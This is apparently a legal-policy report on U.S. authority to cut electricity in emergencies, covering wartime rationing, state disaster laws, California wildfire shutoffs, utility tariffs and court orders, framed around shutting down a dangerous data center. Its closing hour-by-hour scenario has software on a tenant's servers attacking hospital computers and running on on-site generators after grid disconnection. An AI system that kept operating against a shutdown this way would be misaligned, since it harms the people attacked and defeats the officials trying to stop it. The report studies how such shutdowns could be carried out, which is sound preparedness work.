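On the same day, the Commission issued ten binding orders under section 202(c). One required Florida Power & Light to connect its system to a neighboring company's, and another required a 110,000-volt circuit between utilities in New Orleans and Mississippi. The Commission used section 202(c) 22 times during the war and also helped set up "power pools," in which utilities shared their supplies.

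The Commission had declared an emergency and wanted consumption to fall, yet it used its binding authority to increase supply. It may have doubted that section 202(c) let it order customers to use less, or it may have preferred to work with industry, as Roosevelt had asked. The episode still weakens the argument that the energy secretary can use the section to order a shutdown.

Roosevelt also asked Congress to extend daylight saving time, particularly in the Southeast. CQ Researcher quotes him as saying it was essential to conserve electricity "in all possible ways."

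Another agency, the Office of Production Management, set priorities for defense industry and imposed binding limits on power. Its Limitation Order L-16 covered power from named utilities and from other utilities that bought from them. The Federal Register (1941) records that the agency released eight utilities from the order on November 27, most of them in the Carolinas.

As authority for that amendment, the agency cited a defense statute of June 1940, which Congress had widened in May 1941 to let the President allocate any material that defense needs would leave in short supply. It also cited the section of the 1940 draft law that let the government compel factories to fill military orders. It did not cite the Federal Power Act, so these statutes are a better starting point than section 202(c) of that act for lawyers looking for a precedent for compulsory cuts in 1941.

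### The Niagara order of 1942

In January 1942 the War Production Board replaced the Office of Production Management. Its "L" orders mostly limited the production of consumer goods, according to the board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942). On February 28 the board used an L order, L-46, to ration electricity around Niagara Falls, where war industry was again short of power.

The shortage affected an older network that ran at 25 cycles per second rather than the usual 60. The Federal Register (1942) sets out what had to happen whenever that network ran short:

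1. The utilities ran their plants, and the machines that converted power from 60 cycles to 25, so as to give the network as much power as possible. Connected utilities in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and New England had to contribute whatever they could.
2. The utilities cut deliveries to customers with their own generators. These customers could not accept any 25-cycle power unless they were running those generators as hard as they could.
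3. Most other customers had to stay within a quota.
4. If the network was still short, the utilities cut a list of specially protected customers by an equal percentage, but not below a minimum that the Board had set for each.

The quota was based on the customer's highest demand in January 1942:

quota = 200 kW or 50% of January peak demand, whichever is greater

A factory with a January peak of 3,000 kW could draw 1,500 kW, half its peak. One with a peak of 300 kW could draw 200 kW, and a workshop with a peak of 180 kW did not have to cut its use. The Board could change the percentage, exempt war plants and essential civilian services, and hear appeals from customers facing exceptional hardship.

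The order prohibited utilities from delivering more than the quota and added that "no consumer shall accept" more. A customer that exceeded its quota therefore could not excuse itself by saying that the utility had kept supplying power.

The Board could also forbid anyone who willfully violated the order to receive electric power. This was clear federal authority to cut off a particular customer as punishment, whether or not that customer's power was needed elsewhere. The penalty provision treated electricity as a "material subject to allocation," which brought it within the defense statute that Congress had widened in 1941.

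In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act strengthened the allocation power and made willful violations a crime. By December, the War Production Board was also citing this law, as an order in the Federal Register shows. The Board also had practical power over utilities through its *Utilities Order U-1*, which controlled the materials they could receive and keep in stock.

The Niagara order, like the 2026 orders to PJM, relied on customers' own generators before wider cuts, but it also expressly required the utilities to reduce deliveries. The quotas applied only to purchased power, so a factory that could generate all its own electricity could have kept every machine running.

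The Federal Power Commission still had a role at Niagara, where it allotted the electricity produced by extra water that the United States took from the river under a special agreement with Canada. The *Federal Power Commission* entry in the wartime *United States Government Manual* adds that Roosevelt gave the Commission duties in protecting power facilities from sabotage.

### The dimout of 1945

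By 1945 the main concern was coal, which produced about two-thirds of the country's electricity. American utilities burned almost 75 million tons of it a year. The government had first tried voluntary limits. Utah Power & Light's undated notice, *Sign and Show Window Lighting Period is Now From Dusk to 10*, passes on a federal recommendation on when businesses should light their signs and windows.

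In mid-January, James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, asked for an end to "all nonessential lighting and transportation" and a limit of 68 degrees on indoor heating. According to the La Crosse Public Library, J. A. Krug, who now led the War Production Board, responded with a binding order against outdoor advertising lights, decorative lighting and lit shop windows. The goal was to save 2 million tons of coal a year, though some in private industry expected the savings to be far smaller.

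The dimout began on February 1 and covered most of the country. Krug's officials lifted it on May 8, the day the war in Europe ended. Edward Falck, director of the Office of War Utilities, said it had saved 500,000 tons, according to a United Press story reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*. That is about what the planned rate would have saved in three months, although Falck was reporting on his own office's program.

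A shopkeeper could obey the dimout by turning off the window lights while the utility kept supplying power to the building, so the savings depended on thousands of people complying.

### Did wartime control run through Congress?

Law scholars Alexandra Klass and Dave Owen argue in *The President and the Power Grid* that these episodes are poor precedents for President Trump's electricity policies. They write that the wartime government worked mainly through agency programs that Congress had authorized, "not through direct presidential control."

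The Federal Power Commission fits their argument well. Congress created it, gave its five members fixed terms and allowed no more than three to come from one party. After infighting paralyzed his 1938 committee, Roosevelt turned to the Commission because he trusted its technical staff. The Commission also won a dispute with the War Department, which wanted to build coal plants in each industrial center rather than a network connecting the centers.

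The officials who ordered the compulsory cuts, rationing power at Niagara and darkening shop windows in 1945, however, had none of the Commission's independence. Congress gave the allocation power to the President, who delegated it to agencies he had created. The Office for Emergency Management's *Office of Production Management* (1941) traces the agency of that name to Executive Order 8629, and Roosevelt also created the War Production Board by executive order.

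Klass and Owen are right that the wartime orders had a basis in statute, which matters more for a President who wants to act alone. President Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. But the history gives much less support to the idea that an expert agency must stand between the President and the customer. When Congress wanted compulsory rationing, it gave the power to the President and let him choose who would use it.

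### Strikes, Korea and plans for nuclear war

The government also took over utilities to keep them running. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the President seize plants and other facilities needed for the war when a strike threatened production. In February 1944, Roosevelt sent the Army to take over the city-owned power and water system in Los Angeles during a strike. The law was meant to prevent interruptions, though a government that controlled a utility could presumably also shut off its power.

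Lighting restrictions returned in November 1946, more than a year after the fighting ended. Coal miners had struck, and the Truman administration ordered a dimout across much of the eastern United States to save fuel. The government still had its allocation powers because Congress had extended them.

During the Korean War, the Interior Department's Defense Electric Power Administration managed the power industry's defense needs under the new Defense Production Act. Much of the problem was getting enough metal and equipment to build power plants. The California Public Utilities Commission (1951) called the defense production program "the most serious threat to adequate electric resources," because arms factories were using materials that utilities needed. It warned that delays in building plants would lead to scarcity and curtailment.

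The Interior Department later revived the agency on a standby basis for nuclear war. In 1962, President Kennedy directed the department, through Executive Order 10997, to prepare emergency plans for electric power. After an attack, the standby agency, staffed largely by utility executives, would have helped restore service and ration the remaining supply. Kennedy's order did not create a new legal power to disconnect customers, so the planners would still have needed a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

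### What survives

| Authority | What it allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Fuel Control Act, 1917 | Limits on the use of coal | Lapsed after the First World War |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c), 1935 | Emergency connections and transfers of power | In force |
| Defense allocation powers, 1940–42 | Compulsory electricity rationing | Lapsed in stages after the Second World War |
| War Labor Disputes Act, 1943 | Seizure of facilities during strikes | Lapsed in 1947 |
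| Selective Service Act, section 18, 1948 | Seizure of a plant that refuses a military order | In force |

The Defense Production Act restored much of the allocation power in 1950, though its status became doubtful in September 2026. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is a poor substitute because it lets the government take over a plant only if the owner fails to fill a government order for something the armed forces need. It gives the government no grounds to act against an owner who runs a dangerous machine but has refused no such order.

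## What can states order, and how do California's wildfire shutoffs work?

After the world wars, federal officials lost most of their authority to ration electricity, but the states kept theirs. Governors can take control of property and resources in a disaster, and state utility commissions can tell electric companies which customers to serve first in a shortage. California's utilities cut power to thousands of customers even when electricity is plentiful, because a live wire in a windstorm can start a fire. These wildfire shutoffs are the best American precedent for cutting power in a non-grid emergency.

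### What governors can order

Every state has a law that gives its governor extra powers in an emergency. The table compares the laws of California, Texas and Virginia, which all have many data centers, with a Washington State law that deals only with energy.

| Law | What counts as an emergency | What the governor can do |
|---|---|---|
| California Emergency Services Act (Government Code sections 8558, 8567, 8571, 8572 and 8627) | Extreme peril to people or property, too large for one city or county to handle, from causes such as fire, cyberterrorism, a sudden energy shortage or "other conditions" | Issue orders with the force of law, suspend regulations that hinder the response, and commandeer private property for its reasonable value |
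| Texas Disaster Act (Government Code sections 418.004 and 418.014–418.017) | Widespread or severe harm, or the imminent threat of it, from any natural or man-made cause, including a cybersecurity event | Suspend state agencies' rules and commandeer private property, with compensation, for 30 days at a time |
| Virginia Emergency Services and Disaster Law (Code sections 44-146.16 and 44-146.17) | A natural or man-made event that may cause substantial harm, including an industrial accident or a power failure | Control, restrict or allocate the use, sale and distribution of fuel, goods, services and other resources |
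| Washington's energy emergency law (Revised Code chapter 43.21G) | A loss or disruption of energy supply that clearly endangers the public | Set priorities for producing, allocating and consuming energy, and order distributors to carry them out |

Of the general disaster laws, Virginia's fits electricity best. Under it, an order about the "use" of a resource could bind a customer as well as its utility, much as the wartime quotas at Niagara did. Texas law defines an "energy emergency" to cover shortages of petroleum, natural gas and liquid fuel but not electricity, so a governor facing blackouts has to rely on the broader definition of a disaster.

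In California, the governor can also exercise the state's police power, its general authority to protect health and safety. During the 2001 blackouts, Governor Gray Davis used his emergency powers to make retailers reduce their outdoor lighting after closing.

Washington's law is the most explicit about consumption. It also protects distributors from liability when they obey and makes disobedience a crime. But the governor can use it only when the energy supply is in trouble, so the general disaster laws are more useful in other emergencies.

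Commandeering may be the strongest of these powers against a dangerous machine, because a governor who took over a data center would control its generators as well as its grid connection. The state would need people who could enter the site and shut it down safely, and it would have to compensate the owner. A court might ask whether the danger was widespread or severe enough to count as a disaster.

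Federal law limits what governors can seize. In 2001 California Governor Gray Davis commandeered contracts for wholesale electricity, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Power Act did not allow it because the seizure interfered with a federally regulated market. A governor who ordered a utility to open breakers on a transmission line could face a similar objection. The objection is weaker if the order concerns service to one retail customer, because retail service is mostly a state matter.

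### How California has rationed electricity

Governors act mainly in disasters, but state commissions regulate utilities all the time. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has ordered customers to use less electricity during several shortages. It used this authority most fully in 1948, in an episode that *An energy crisis from the past* (Ross, 1973) describes in detail.

Northern California then got about two-thirds of its generating capacity from dams. The winter of 1947–48 was extremely dry, and farmers were running irrigation pumps in February to make up for the missing rain. The commission's staff expected supply to fall at least 10% short of demand. On February 24 the commission held a hearing, and two days later its emergency rules took effect. They had eight parts, including these:

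- Utilities could lower the voltage by up to 5% and let the grid's frequency drop below 60 Hz.
- They could cut off customers with a peak demand above 500 kW.
- Stores had to black out their show windows.
- Homes, factories and businesses had to keep to 90% of what they had used in the same month of 1947.

The rules worked badly at first. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the region's main utility, sometimes telephoned large customers only a few hours before cutting their power. Companies complained that the cuts were sudden and arbitrary. Lowering the frequency of the current made clocks lose six minutes a day and spoiled tin plate at steel mills.

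On March 16 the commission appointed one of its engineers, Robert O'Brien, as Emergency Power Director and gave him full authority over the shortage. O'Brien lowered the limit for industry to 80% but stopped utilities from cutting off large customers except in emergencies that endangered future operations. A customer who broke the rules got two notices. After that, the utility could disconnect them on three days' notice, with a commission representative present. O'Brien relied on persuasion for households.

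By mid-April, PG&E was selling about 13% less energy than a year earlier. Ross cautions that nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the effects of daylight saving time and the heavy spring rain, which refilled the reservoirs and reduced the need for pumping. The commission lifted the last restrictions in May.

The CPUC next faced an oil shortage. In 1973 its *Interim Opinion* ordered utilities to file plans for cutting consumption, and called rolling blackouts the last and most undesirable step. That November, after Arab countries embargoed oil shipments to the United States, the commission told utilities to seek a voluntary 10% reduction. The CPUC's *Second Interim Order* (1974) raised the goal to 15% and added mandatory limits. Billboards had to be turned off by 9 p.m., and businesses could not use electricity to heat their premises above 68 degrees. The commission made utilities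 write these limits into their tariffs, so a customer who ignored them violated the terms of service.

Before issuing that order, the commission held a hearing on whether it had the authority. No statute mentioned such limits, so it relied on general provisions that let it set standards for safe and adequate service, including section 451 of the Public Utilities Code. It reasoned that if it could set those standards when electricity was plentiful, it could also set them when electricity was scarce. California's utilities later relied on the same section to cut power for fire safety.

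The fuel threat had eased somewhat by May, according to the CPUC (1974). Two years later, the commission set statewide priorities for curtailment and required updated plans for rotating outages (CPUC, 1982). *Section 2774* of the California Public Utilities Code now requires the commission to order temporary reductions that reflect such priorities whenever a utility cannot meet demand or buy enough power elsewhere.

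These powers do not cover city-owned utilities, such as the one that serves Los Angeles. In 1951 the CPUC acknowledged that any curtailment program would depend on those utilities' voluntary cooperation. Los Angeles adopted its own compulsory plan in December 1973.

### How utilities gained the power to cut electricity for fire safety

A "public safety power shutoff" is a power cut that a utility makes to keep its lines from starting a wildfire. Southern California Edison began the practice in 2003, when bark beetles had killed large numbers of trees near its lines. No statute created it. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021), Edison started the program on its own initiative and obtained the commission's approval afterwards. Edison used the program once, cutting off about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours.

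Edison relied on section 451, which requires a utility's service and equipment to promote the safety of "its patrons, employees, and the public." It reasoned that a blackout would do less harm than a fire.

In October 2007, fires driven by the dry Santa Ana winds killed 17 people in Southern California. Power lines reportedly started several of the worst ones. The next year, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) proposed to cut power whenever sustained winds reached 35 miles per hour, or gusts reached 55 with sustained winds of 30. In 2009, the CPUC's *Decision Denying Without Prejudice San Diego Gas & Electric Company's Application* rejected the plan because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to people who would lose power. But it also held that section 451 and the related section 399.2(a) already gave SDG&E authority to cut power in an emergency.

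This left open how bad conditions had to be before SDG&E could shut off power. SDG&E had built most of its overhead lines to withstand winds of 56 miles per hour. The commission's safety staff argued that shutting off power at wind speeds below 91 miles per hour would be unreasonable because state rules required the lines to withstand that speed. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Decision 09-09-030 and Adopting Fire Safety Requirements* (2012) rejected a minimum speed. It left the choice of when to shut off power to SDG&E, which knew its equipment and the local weather, and the commission kept the right to review that choice afterwards.

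In 2018 the commission applied its shutoff rules to all of California's investor-owned utilities, some of whose equipment had started fires the year before. The legislature then passed Senate Bill 901, which requires utilities to include shutoff procedures in their annual wildfire plans. Legislators evidently accepted by then that utilities had the authority to shut off electricity, which makes that authority harder to challenge.

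### How a utility decides

Wind matters so much because the risk rises very steeply. SDG&E estimated how often its wooden poles would break at different speeds. Applied to 10,000 poles of the weaker of its two main grades, its estimates give these results:

| Wind speed | Expected broken poles out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 60 mph | 1–3 |
| 70 mph | 7–22 |
| 80 mph | 38–142 |
| 100 mph | 879–2,697 |

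The commission thought these figures were probably too high, partly because they assume that the wind hits every pole and wire at the worst angle. Most failures also do not start a fire. In two severe windstorms that coincided with official fire-weather warnings, SDG&E's equipment failed 149 times and reportedly started three fires, which burned more than 207,000 acres. The case for a shutoff therefore depends more on how much a fire could destroy than on how likely one is.

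A shutoff usually goes like this:

1. About a week ahead, the utility's forecasters look for strong winds and dry vegetation, and the utility publishes the areas at risk.
2. The utility compares the forecast with the strength and condition of its lines in each area. It also considers gentler measures, such as sensitive relays that cut power within milliseconds of a fault.
3. It weighs the risk of fire against the harm from a blackout. The commission presumes that power should stay on and treats a shutoff as a last resort.
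4. Where possible, it warns customers connected directly to the transmission network 48 to 72 hours ahead. SDG&E's *7-Day PSPS Potential* promises other customers notice about 48 hours, 24 hours and a few hours before.
5. It opens the breakers.
6. When the wind drops, crews inspect the lines before switching them back on, because a branch on a wire could start the fire that the shutoff was meant to prevent.
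7. Within 10 business days of the end of the shutoff, the utility reports to the commission on why it acted, how many customers lost power and what wind damage it found.

The harm in step 3 can be serious. In 2009 the commission found that telephone networks could start to fail after 4 to 12 hours, as their batteries ran down. That could stop people from calling 911 or receiving evacuation orders. Water pumps that firefighters need might stop, and portable generators can start fires.

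### October 2019

The largest shutoffs came in the fall of 2019. Between October 2 and November 26, California's three big investor-owned utilities cut power 13 times. The commission counted 2,153,906 customer accounts that lost power, including 76,978 for customers who depended on electricity for medical needs. These totals count an account each time it lost power, but one account can serve a whole household or business.

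PG&E was responsible for most of this. Its shutoff of October 9 affected more than 700,000 accounts, and the one that began on October 26 affected more than 900,000 and lasted until November 1. Many of those customers had no power for more than 48 hours.

The Rural County Representatives of California (RCRC), an association of county governments, reported widespread communications failures that endangered the public and hindered emergency response, and said some places also lost their gas supply. According to RCRC, the commission's staff found that all the utilities had coordinated poorly with public safety agencies and given too little thought to people with disabilities and other special needs. The commission also examined whether PG&E's website, maps and call centers had failed when customers needed them.

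The CPUC penalized PG&E $106 million for breaking its shutoff rules in fall 2019. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits at the governor's request, which reduced the penalty to $20 million. In June 2021 the CPUC (2021) found that all three utilities had broken its rules in many of the 2019 shutoffs. It barred them from recovering revenue lost in future shutoffs until they do better at weighing the harm to the public. A year later it proposed fines of more than $22 million for shutoffs in 2020, nearly all of it for PG&E and Southern California Edison, according to Axios' *California regulator to fine utilities $22M over power shutoffs* (2022).

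The 2019 penalties concerned how the utilities carried out the shutoffs and did not settle whether cutting the power was justified. As of June 2021, the commission had never reviewed whether any decision to call a wildfire shutoff was reasonable, though it insisted that it could. The California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Gantner v. PG&E* also left customers little recourse in the courts.

The rules for carrying out a shutoff became much more detailed. Utilities must now open centers where people can charge medical devices, hold exercises before fire season and identify the circuits most likely to lose power. Enforcement has been less strict than one might expect from the rules. In 2024 a disability-rights group asked the CPUC to take action against Edison for "substantial failures" to notify customers in 2023 and 2024. The CPUC denied the request and closed the proceeding in which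 it had written most of the rules. It considered its staff's continuing reviews sufficient.

Shutoffs are now routine. In 2026 PG&E reported on shutoffs in May and July, and thousands of its customers lost power in September. In mid-October it cut power to nearly 70,000 customers, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026), and later that month it warned of more shutoffs in seven counties. These numbers are far below 2019's, but milder weather could explain some of the difference. Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) responds to complaints about how often the utility cuts power. Since August, the commission has required the big utilities to report these outages separately from others, as RCRC had urged.

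### What if the danger is inside the customer's building?

California's wildfire shutoffs show that a utility can lawfully cut power to many customers without a declared emergency or anyone's permission, even when nothing is wrong with the electricity supply. But these shutoffs all prevent harm from the utility's own wires. Cutting power to stop a dangerous machine inside a customer's building would be harder to justify legally.

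The wording of section 451 gives the utility some support because it refers to the safety of the public without specifying the source of the danger. Section 399.2(a) makes utilities responsible for "service turnons and turnoffs" on their own networks. The commission has also described the authority broadly, as a power to cut electricity "in emergency situations when necessary to protect public safety."

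Section 451 as a whole, though, concerns the safety of the utility's own service and equipment. The commission's shutoff rules apply to wildfires "caused by utility infrastructure," and when the commission reviews a shutoff, it considers facts such as wind speed, the age of the poles and the dryness of the vegetation. A court could easily conclude that the authority covers only dangers that the electricity itself creates. Those would include live wiring in a flooded building, even though the wiring belongs to the customer, but probably not a computer that is dangerous because of the program it is running.

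The commission let SDG&E decide when to cut power because the company knew its own lines better than anyone else. That reasoning counts against letting a utility decide when to shut off a data center, because the utility knows how much electricity the data center uses but has almost no way of knowing what the computers are doing. It would have to rely on someone else's judgment that they were dangerous, and would be in a much stronger position if that judgment came from a public official with authority to act on it.

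A utility must also show that a shutoff would do more good than harm. Opening a breaker makes a power line safe almost at once, but a data center with backup generators could keep running, so the shutoff might only cut off any neighbors on the same circuit. The notice rules would be less of an obstacle. Two days' warning could defeat the purpose with a hostile operator, but the commission asks only for as much notice as is feasible.

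The commission might have a better claim than the utility. In 1974 it banned only particular uses of electricity, such as decorative lighting. It also maintained that its authority over safe service does not depend on a shortage. It could try to combine these positions and prohibit a use of electricity because that use is dangerous. However, the 1974 bans were meant to save fuel, and a customer would argue that the commission's authority to regulate utilities does not extend to computers.

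## When can a single customer be disconnected?

A utility can disconnect a single customer for reasons listed in its terms of service, even without a disaster or a shortage. These reasons include dangerous wiring and often a request from a public authority. A judge can also order a site to stop operating and may be able to make the utility help.

### The duty to serve

Because a utility usually has a monopoly over the local wires, American law requires it to serve everyone in its territory on equal terms and to have a good reason before it stops serving a customer. In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI wanted 150 MW for a supercomputer in Memphis. The city's utility gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency. Jeff Lyash, then head of TVA, said it had an obligation to serve. "Our answer will always be yes," he added, though TVA could set conditions, according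 to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

A utility that disconnects someone without a valid reason may have to pay damages. Most of the valid reasons are in its tariff.

### What two Virginia tariffs allow

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its utilities include investor-owned Dominion Energy and the customer-owned Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC). The table compares Dominion Energy's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) with NOVEC's *Terms and Conditions for Providing Electric Service* (2024).

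| Reason for disconnection | Dominion | NOVEC |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring or equipment that is unsafe or unsuitable for receiving electricity | No notice | No notice |
| Use of electricity that interferes with other customers' supply | No notice | No notice |
| Suspected theft of electricity | No notice | No notice |
| A supply shortage or "other cases of emergency" | Not listed | No notice |
| Action by a public authority "having jurisdiction" | On request | When ordered, without notice |
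| Unpaid bills | Ten days' notice | Ten days' notice |
| Breaking the utility's other terms | Ten days' notice | Written notice |

Neither list includes using electricity for something illegal. Like California's section 451, the safety clauses probably cover overheating switchgear but not a dangerous program. Dominion's terms also make electricity the customer's property once it reaches the customer's side of the connection, and disclaim liability for what happens to it there. These terms would make it awkward for Dominion to claim a right to police how its customers use power.

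NOVEC's phrase "other cases of emergency" is broader as written. But it comes after "unavoidable shortages or interruptions" in the cooperative's own supply, so a court might read it as narrowly as "other causes" in section 202(c).

The public-authority clause is more promising. Dominion's wording is the stronger of the two because it commits the company to disconnect a customer whenever an authority with jurisdiction asks. Dominion Energy's customer page, *How can we help you?*, adds that the company will not restore service until that authority agrees. Dominion also disclaims liability for any damage the disconnection causes, so it risks little by complying.

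The clause does not give officials any new powers. A fire marshal has jurisdiction over a fire hazard, but probably not over software. Virginia's governor would have a better claim to jurisdiction during a declared emergency, since the state's disaster law covers the use and distribution of resources. A city or county might also have jurisdiction, since Virginia law lets local governments sue to end a public nuisance and act directly when one imminently threatens life or property.

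A customer could object that Virginia Code *§ 56-247.1* forbids electric utilities to terminate service without ten days' notice by mail. The sentence requiring notice makes no exception for danger or official requests. Still, a court is unlikely to hold that a utility must keep supplying power to a burning building for ten days. It might be less forgiving if an official had plenty of time to mail the notice.

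Dominion restricts customers' use of other power sources while it supplies them, but lets them use those sources when its delivery fails or stops. A disconnected data center could therefore start its generators without breaking Dominion's terms.

### Contracts that allow interruption

Some large customers agree in advance to use less power when asked. In one TVA *PowerFlex Agreement*, Union Data Diner accepted cuts on five minutes' notice by telephone. TVA decides "in its sole judgment" whether the reliability of its system, or any part of it, requires a cut. It can also call for cuts to reduce demand, for up to 96 hours a year under the option the company chose.

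In return, the company gets a discount. At the agreement's 2024 rates, a customer with a steady 50 MW of interruptible load would earn about $473,500 a month, not counting smaller bonuses for signing up early:

monthly credit = 50,000 kW × ($4.76 + $4.71) = $473,500

A customer that completely ignored one interruption would owe a charge of the same size, plus at least $7,500 for each hour. The customer reduces its own load, so TVA's first remedy for a refusal is to charge it money. An unpaid charge counts as an unpaid power bill, so the local utility could eventually disconnect the site, but much too late for an emergency.

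Interconnection agreements, which set the conditions for joining the grid, can be broader. FERC's standard agreement for large power plants defines an emergency to include anything "imminently likely to endanger life or property." During such an emergency, the transmission company can act to protect public health and safety. This could matter for a data center whose on-site power plant also connects to the grid. The definition does not require a problem on the grid, although a court might limit it to dangers from the plant or the wires. But disconnecting the plant from the grid would not stop it from powering the data center.

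Cities could negotiate more direct authority to cut a data center's power. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2025), by Brennan and Finn of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes ways to restrain data center growth. One is for local governments, when they approve a project's energy supply, to reserve the right to curb or shut it down during citywide emergencies. The institute acknowledges that a city may need the cooperation of its utility or state regulators.

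In the institute's example, the aim is to keep homes supplied during a heat wave. But a city could write the clause to cover any serious danger to the public and require the owner to shut down the generators too. An owner who had agreed to this would have a weaker objection than one facing a surprise order. However, a city can usually bargain this way only before it approves a project, which leaves out the data centers already running.

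### The right to object first

The Constitution limits how some utilities can disconnect customers. In 1972, Willie and Mary Craft moved into a Memphis house with two sets of meters and began receiving two bills. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), cut them off five times in about a year. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but nobody there adequately explained how to dispute a bill.

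In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the Crafts, who were customers of the utility. State law allowed the utility to disconnect customers only for good cause, which gave them a property interest in continued service. Before disconnecting a customer over a disputed bill, the utility therefore had to explain how to object and offer a meeting, which could be informal, with an employee who had authority to correct mistakes.

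A billing dispute can wait a few days for a hearing, but a serious danger may require immediate action. The Court weighed the harm to the customer, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Under that test, an official facing imminent deaths would have a strong argument for cutting the power first and hearing objections promptly afterward. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court had allowed city inspectors to destroy food they judged rotten before its owner got a hearing.

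*Craft* binds utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, but generally not private ones such as Dominion. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), the Court held that a private company's decision to disconnect a customer was not an act of the state, even though Pennsylvania regulated the company. A customer of a private utility must rely mainly on state law and the tariff.

When an official asks a private utility to disconnect a customer, the customer can challenge the official's action. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), California's Supreme Court considered a state rule that required phone companies to cut off service when police said a customer was using it illegally. The court ruled that police first had to show probable cause to an impartial tribunal, and that the customer had to get a prompt chance to respond. The decision does not bind Virginia, but it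 is a good reason to doubt that a phone call from an official would always be enough to cut off a customer's power.

### Los Angeles party houses and cryptocurrency mines

Los Angeles came unusually close to using power cuts to respond to an emergency unrelated to the grid. In August 2020, people were renting hillside mansions for large parties despite a COVID-19 ban on gatherings. Mayor Eric Garcetti used his emergency authority to have the city's utility cut off water and power to houses that repeatedly broke the rules. After police verified a party and gave notice, the city would ask the utility to shut off service within 48 hours.

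On August 19 the city cut power to a house in the Hollywood Hills that several TikTok performers were renting. Prosecutors charged two of them with misdemeanors later that month. No court appears to have ruled on whether the shutoff itself was lawful.

The danger came from what people were doing inside the house. The city also owned the utility, so Garcetti did not have to persuade a private company to cooperate. But the shutoff worked by making the house unpleasant to use, and the city could wait two days. An operator with generators and a strong reason to keep going would be harder to discourage.

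Utilities have had more conventional reasons for acting against cryptocurrency mines, whose computers run around the clock to earn digital money. China's government ordered mines cut off, but the publicly owned utility in Chelan County, Washington, acted to protect its equipment. It stopped accepting applications from new miners in March 2018 and moved to disconnect those who had started without permission. Some were running banks of computers in houses, where the constant heavy load could overheat wires and transformers meant for household use. Dominion could respond to a similar problem under its terms, which require customers to get its consent before substantially changing their load.

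### What a court can order

A court order can cover the computers themselves. The fastest kind is a temporary restraining order, which forbids specific actions until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. Anyone with a legal claim against the site's operator can ask for one, including a victim, a city or a state attorney general. The judge considers whether the claim is likely to succeed, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side and whether it would serve the public.

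In federal court, a judge can issue the order without hearing from the operator if sworn evidence shows that serious harm will occur before the operator can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must describe any attempt to notify the operator or explain why there was none. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the operator's consent. Judges can hear urgent requests within hours.

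A claim could be based on public nuisance, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with a community's health, safety or comfort. Public officials usually bring these cases, since a private person must have suffered some special harm to sue. In the fall of 2022, Niagara Falls, New York, sued to close cryptocurrency mines that it accused of breaking zoning rules and disturbing residents with noise. A state judge ordered operations to stop that December. States have also begun to sue AI companies, though judges would be much less familiar with a claim that a program is a public nuisance than with one about noise.

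Courts have already helped stop dangerous software. In April 2011 the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a program that had infected many computers and stolen banking details. The order let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and send infected machines a command to stop running it. This was more precise than cutting power, but it worked only because investigators knew how to control the program.

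### Can a court make the utility help?

A restraining order binds the people it names and anyone who knows about it and is actively working with them. The order may not bind a utility that only sells power to the site. The applicant could avoid this problem by suing the utility as well. A federal judge can also use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

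The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court order to record the numbers dialed from two telephones. They needed spare telephone lines to do this without alerting the suspects, and the company refused to provide them. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the judge could require the company to help, even though it had done nothing wrong and was not a party to the case.

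The majority relied on several facts that would often be true of an electric utility. The company was a regulated business with a duty to the public, suspects were using its facilities for a continuing crime, helping took little effort, and the government was paying for the work. Electric utilities routinely disconnect customers, so disconnecting one more is not much of a burden.

The government might have more trouble showing that the utility's help is necessary. The FBI had no other workable way to record the calls, but officers might be able to enter a data center and switch off the machines. The government would have a better case if the operator had locked the doors or if entering would take too long.

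A court also cannot use the Act to create a case where there is none. The telephone order supported an earlier authorization to record the numbers, and an order to an electric utility would likewise have to support a warrant, injunction or other decision within the court's authority. The court may have to hear the utility's objections first. Techdirt's *DOJ Using Antiquated 1789 'All Writs Act'* (2014) quotes a judge who insisted on giving a phone manufacturer a chance to object before making it help unlock a device.

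Objections can delay compliance with a court order. The judge in the telephone case issued the order on March 19, 1976, but the company did not provide the lines until April 9, after two courts had refused to suspend the order. A three-week delay would make a court order useless in most emergencies.

### One data center, hour by hour

Suppose a 40 MW data center in Dominion's territory has its own substation and backup generators. Software on one tenant's servers is breaking into hospital computers, and the operator refuses to stop it. The governor asks Dominion to cut the power, while the state's attorney general goes to court. The times below are optimistic guesses that assume officials have prepared and nobody at Dominion objects.

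| Time | Request to Dominion | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Officials confirm the source of the attacks | Officials confirm the source of the attacks |
| Hour 1 | The governor declares an emergency and sends a written request | State lawyers collect sworn statements from hospitals and investigators |
| Hour 2 | Dominion's lawyers check the governor's authority | The lawyers file suit and ask for an emergency hearing |
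| Hour 3 | Dominion opens the substation's breakers; batteries and then generators take over | A judge hears the request by video |
| Hour 4 | The attacks continue on generator power | The judge orders the operator to shut down the tenant's servers |
| Hour 5 | The operator asks a court to restore grid power | Officers deliver the order; the operator must comply or risk punishment for contempt |

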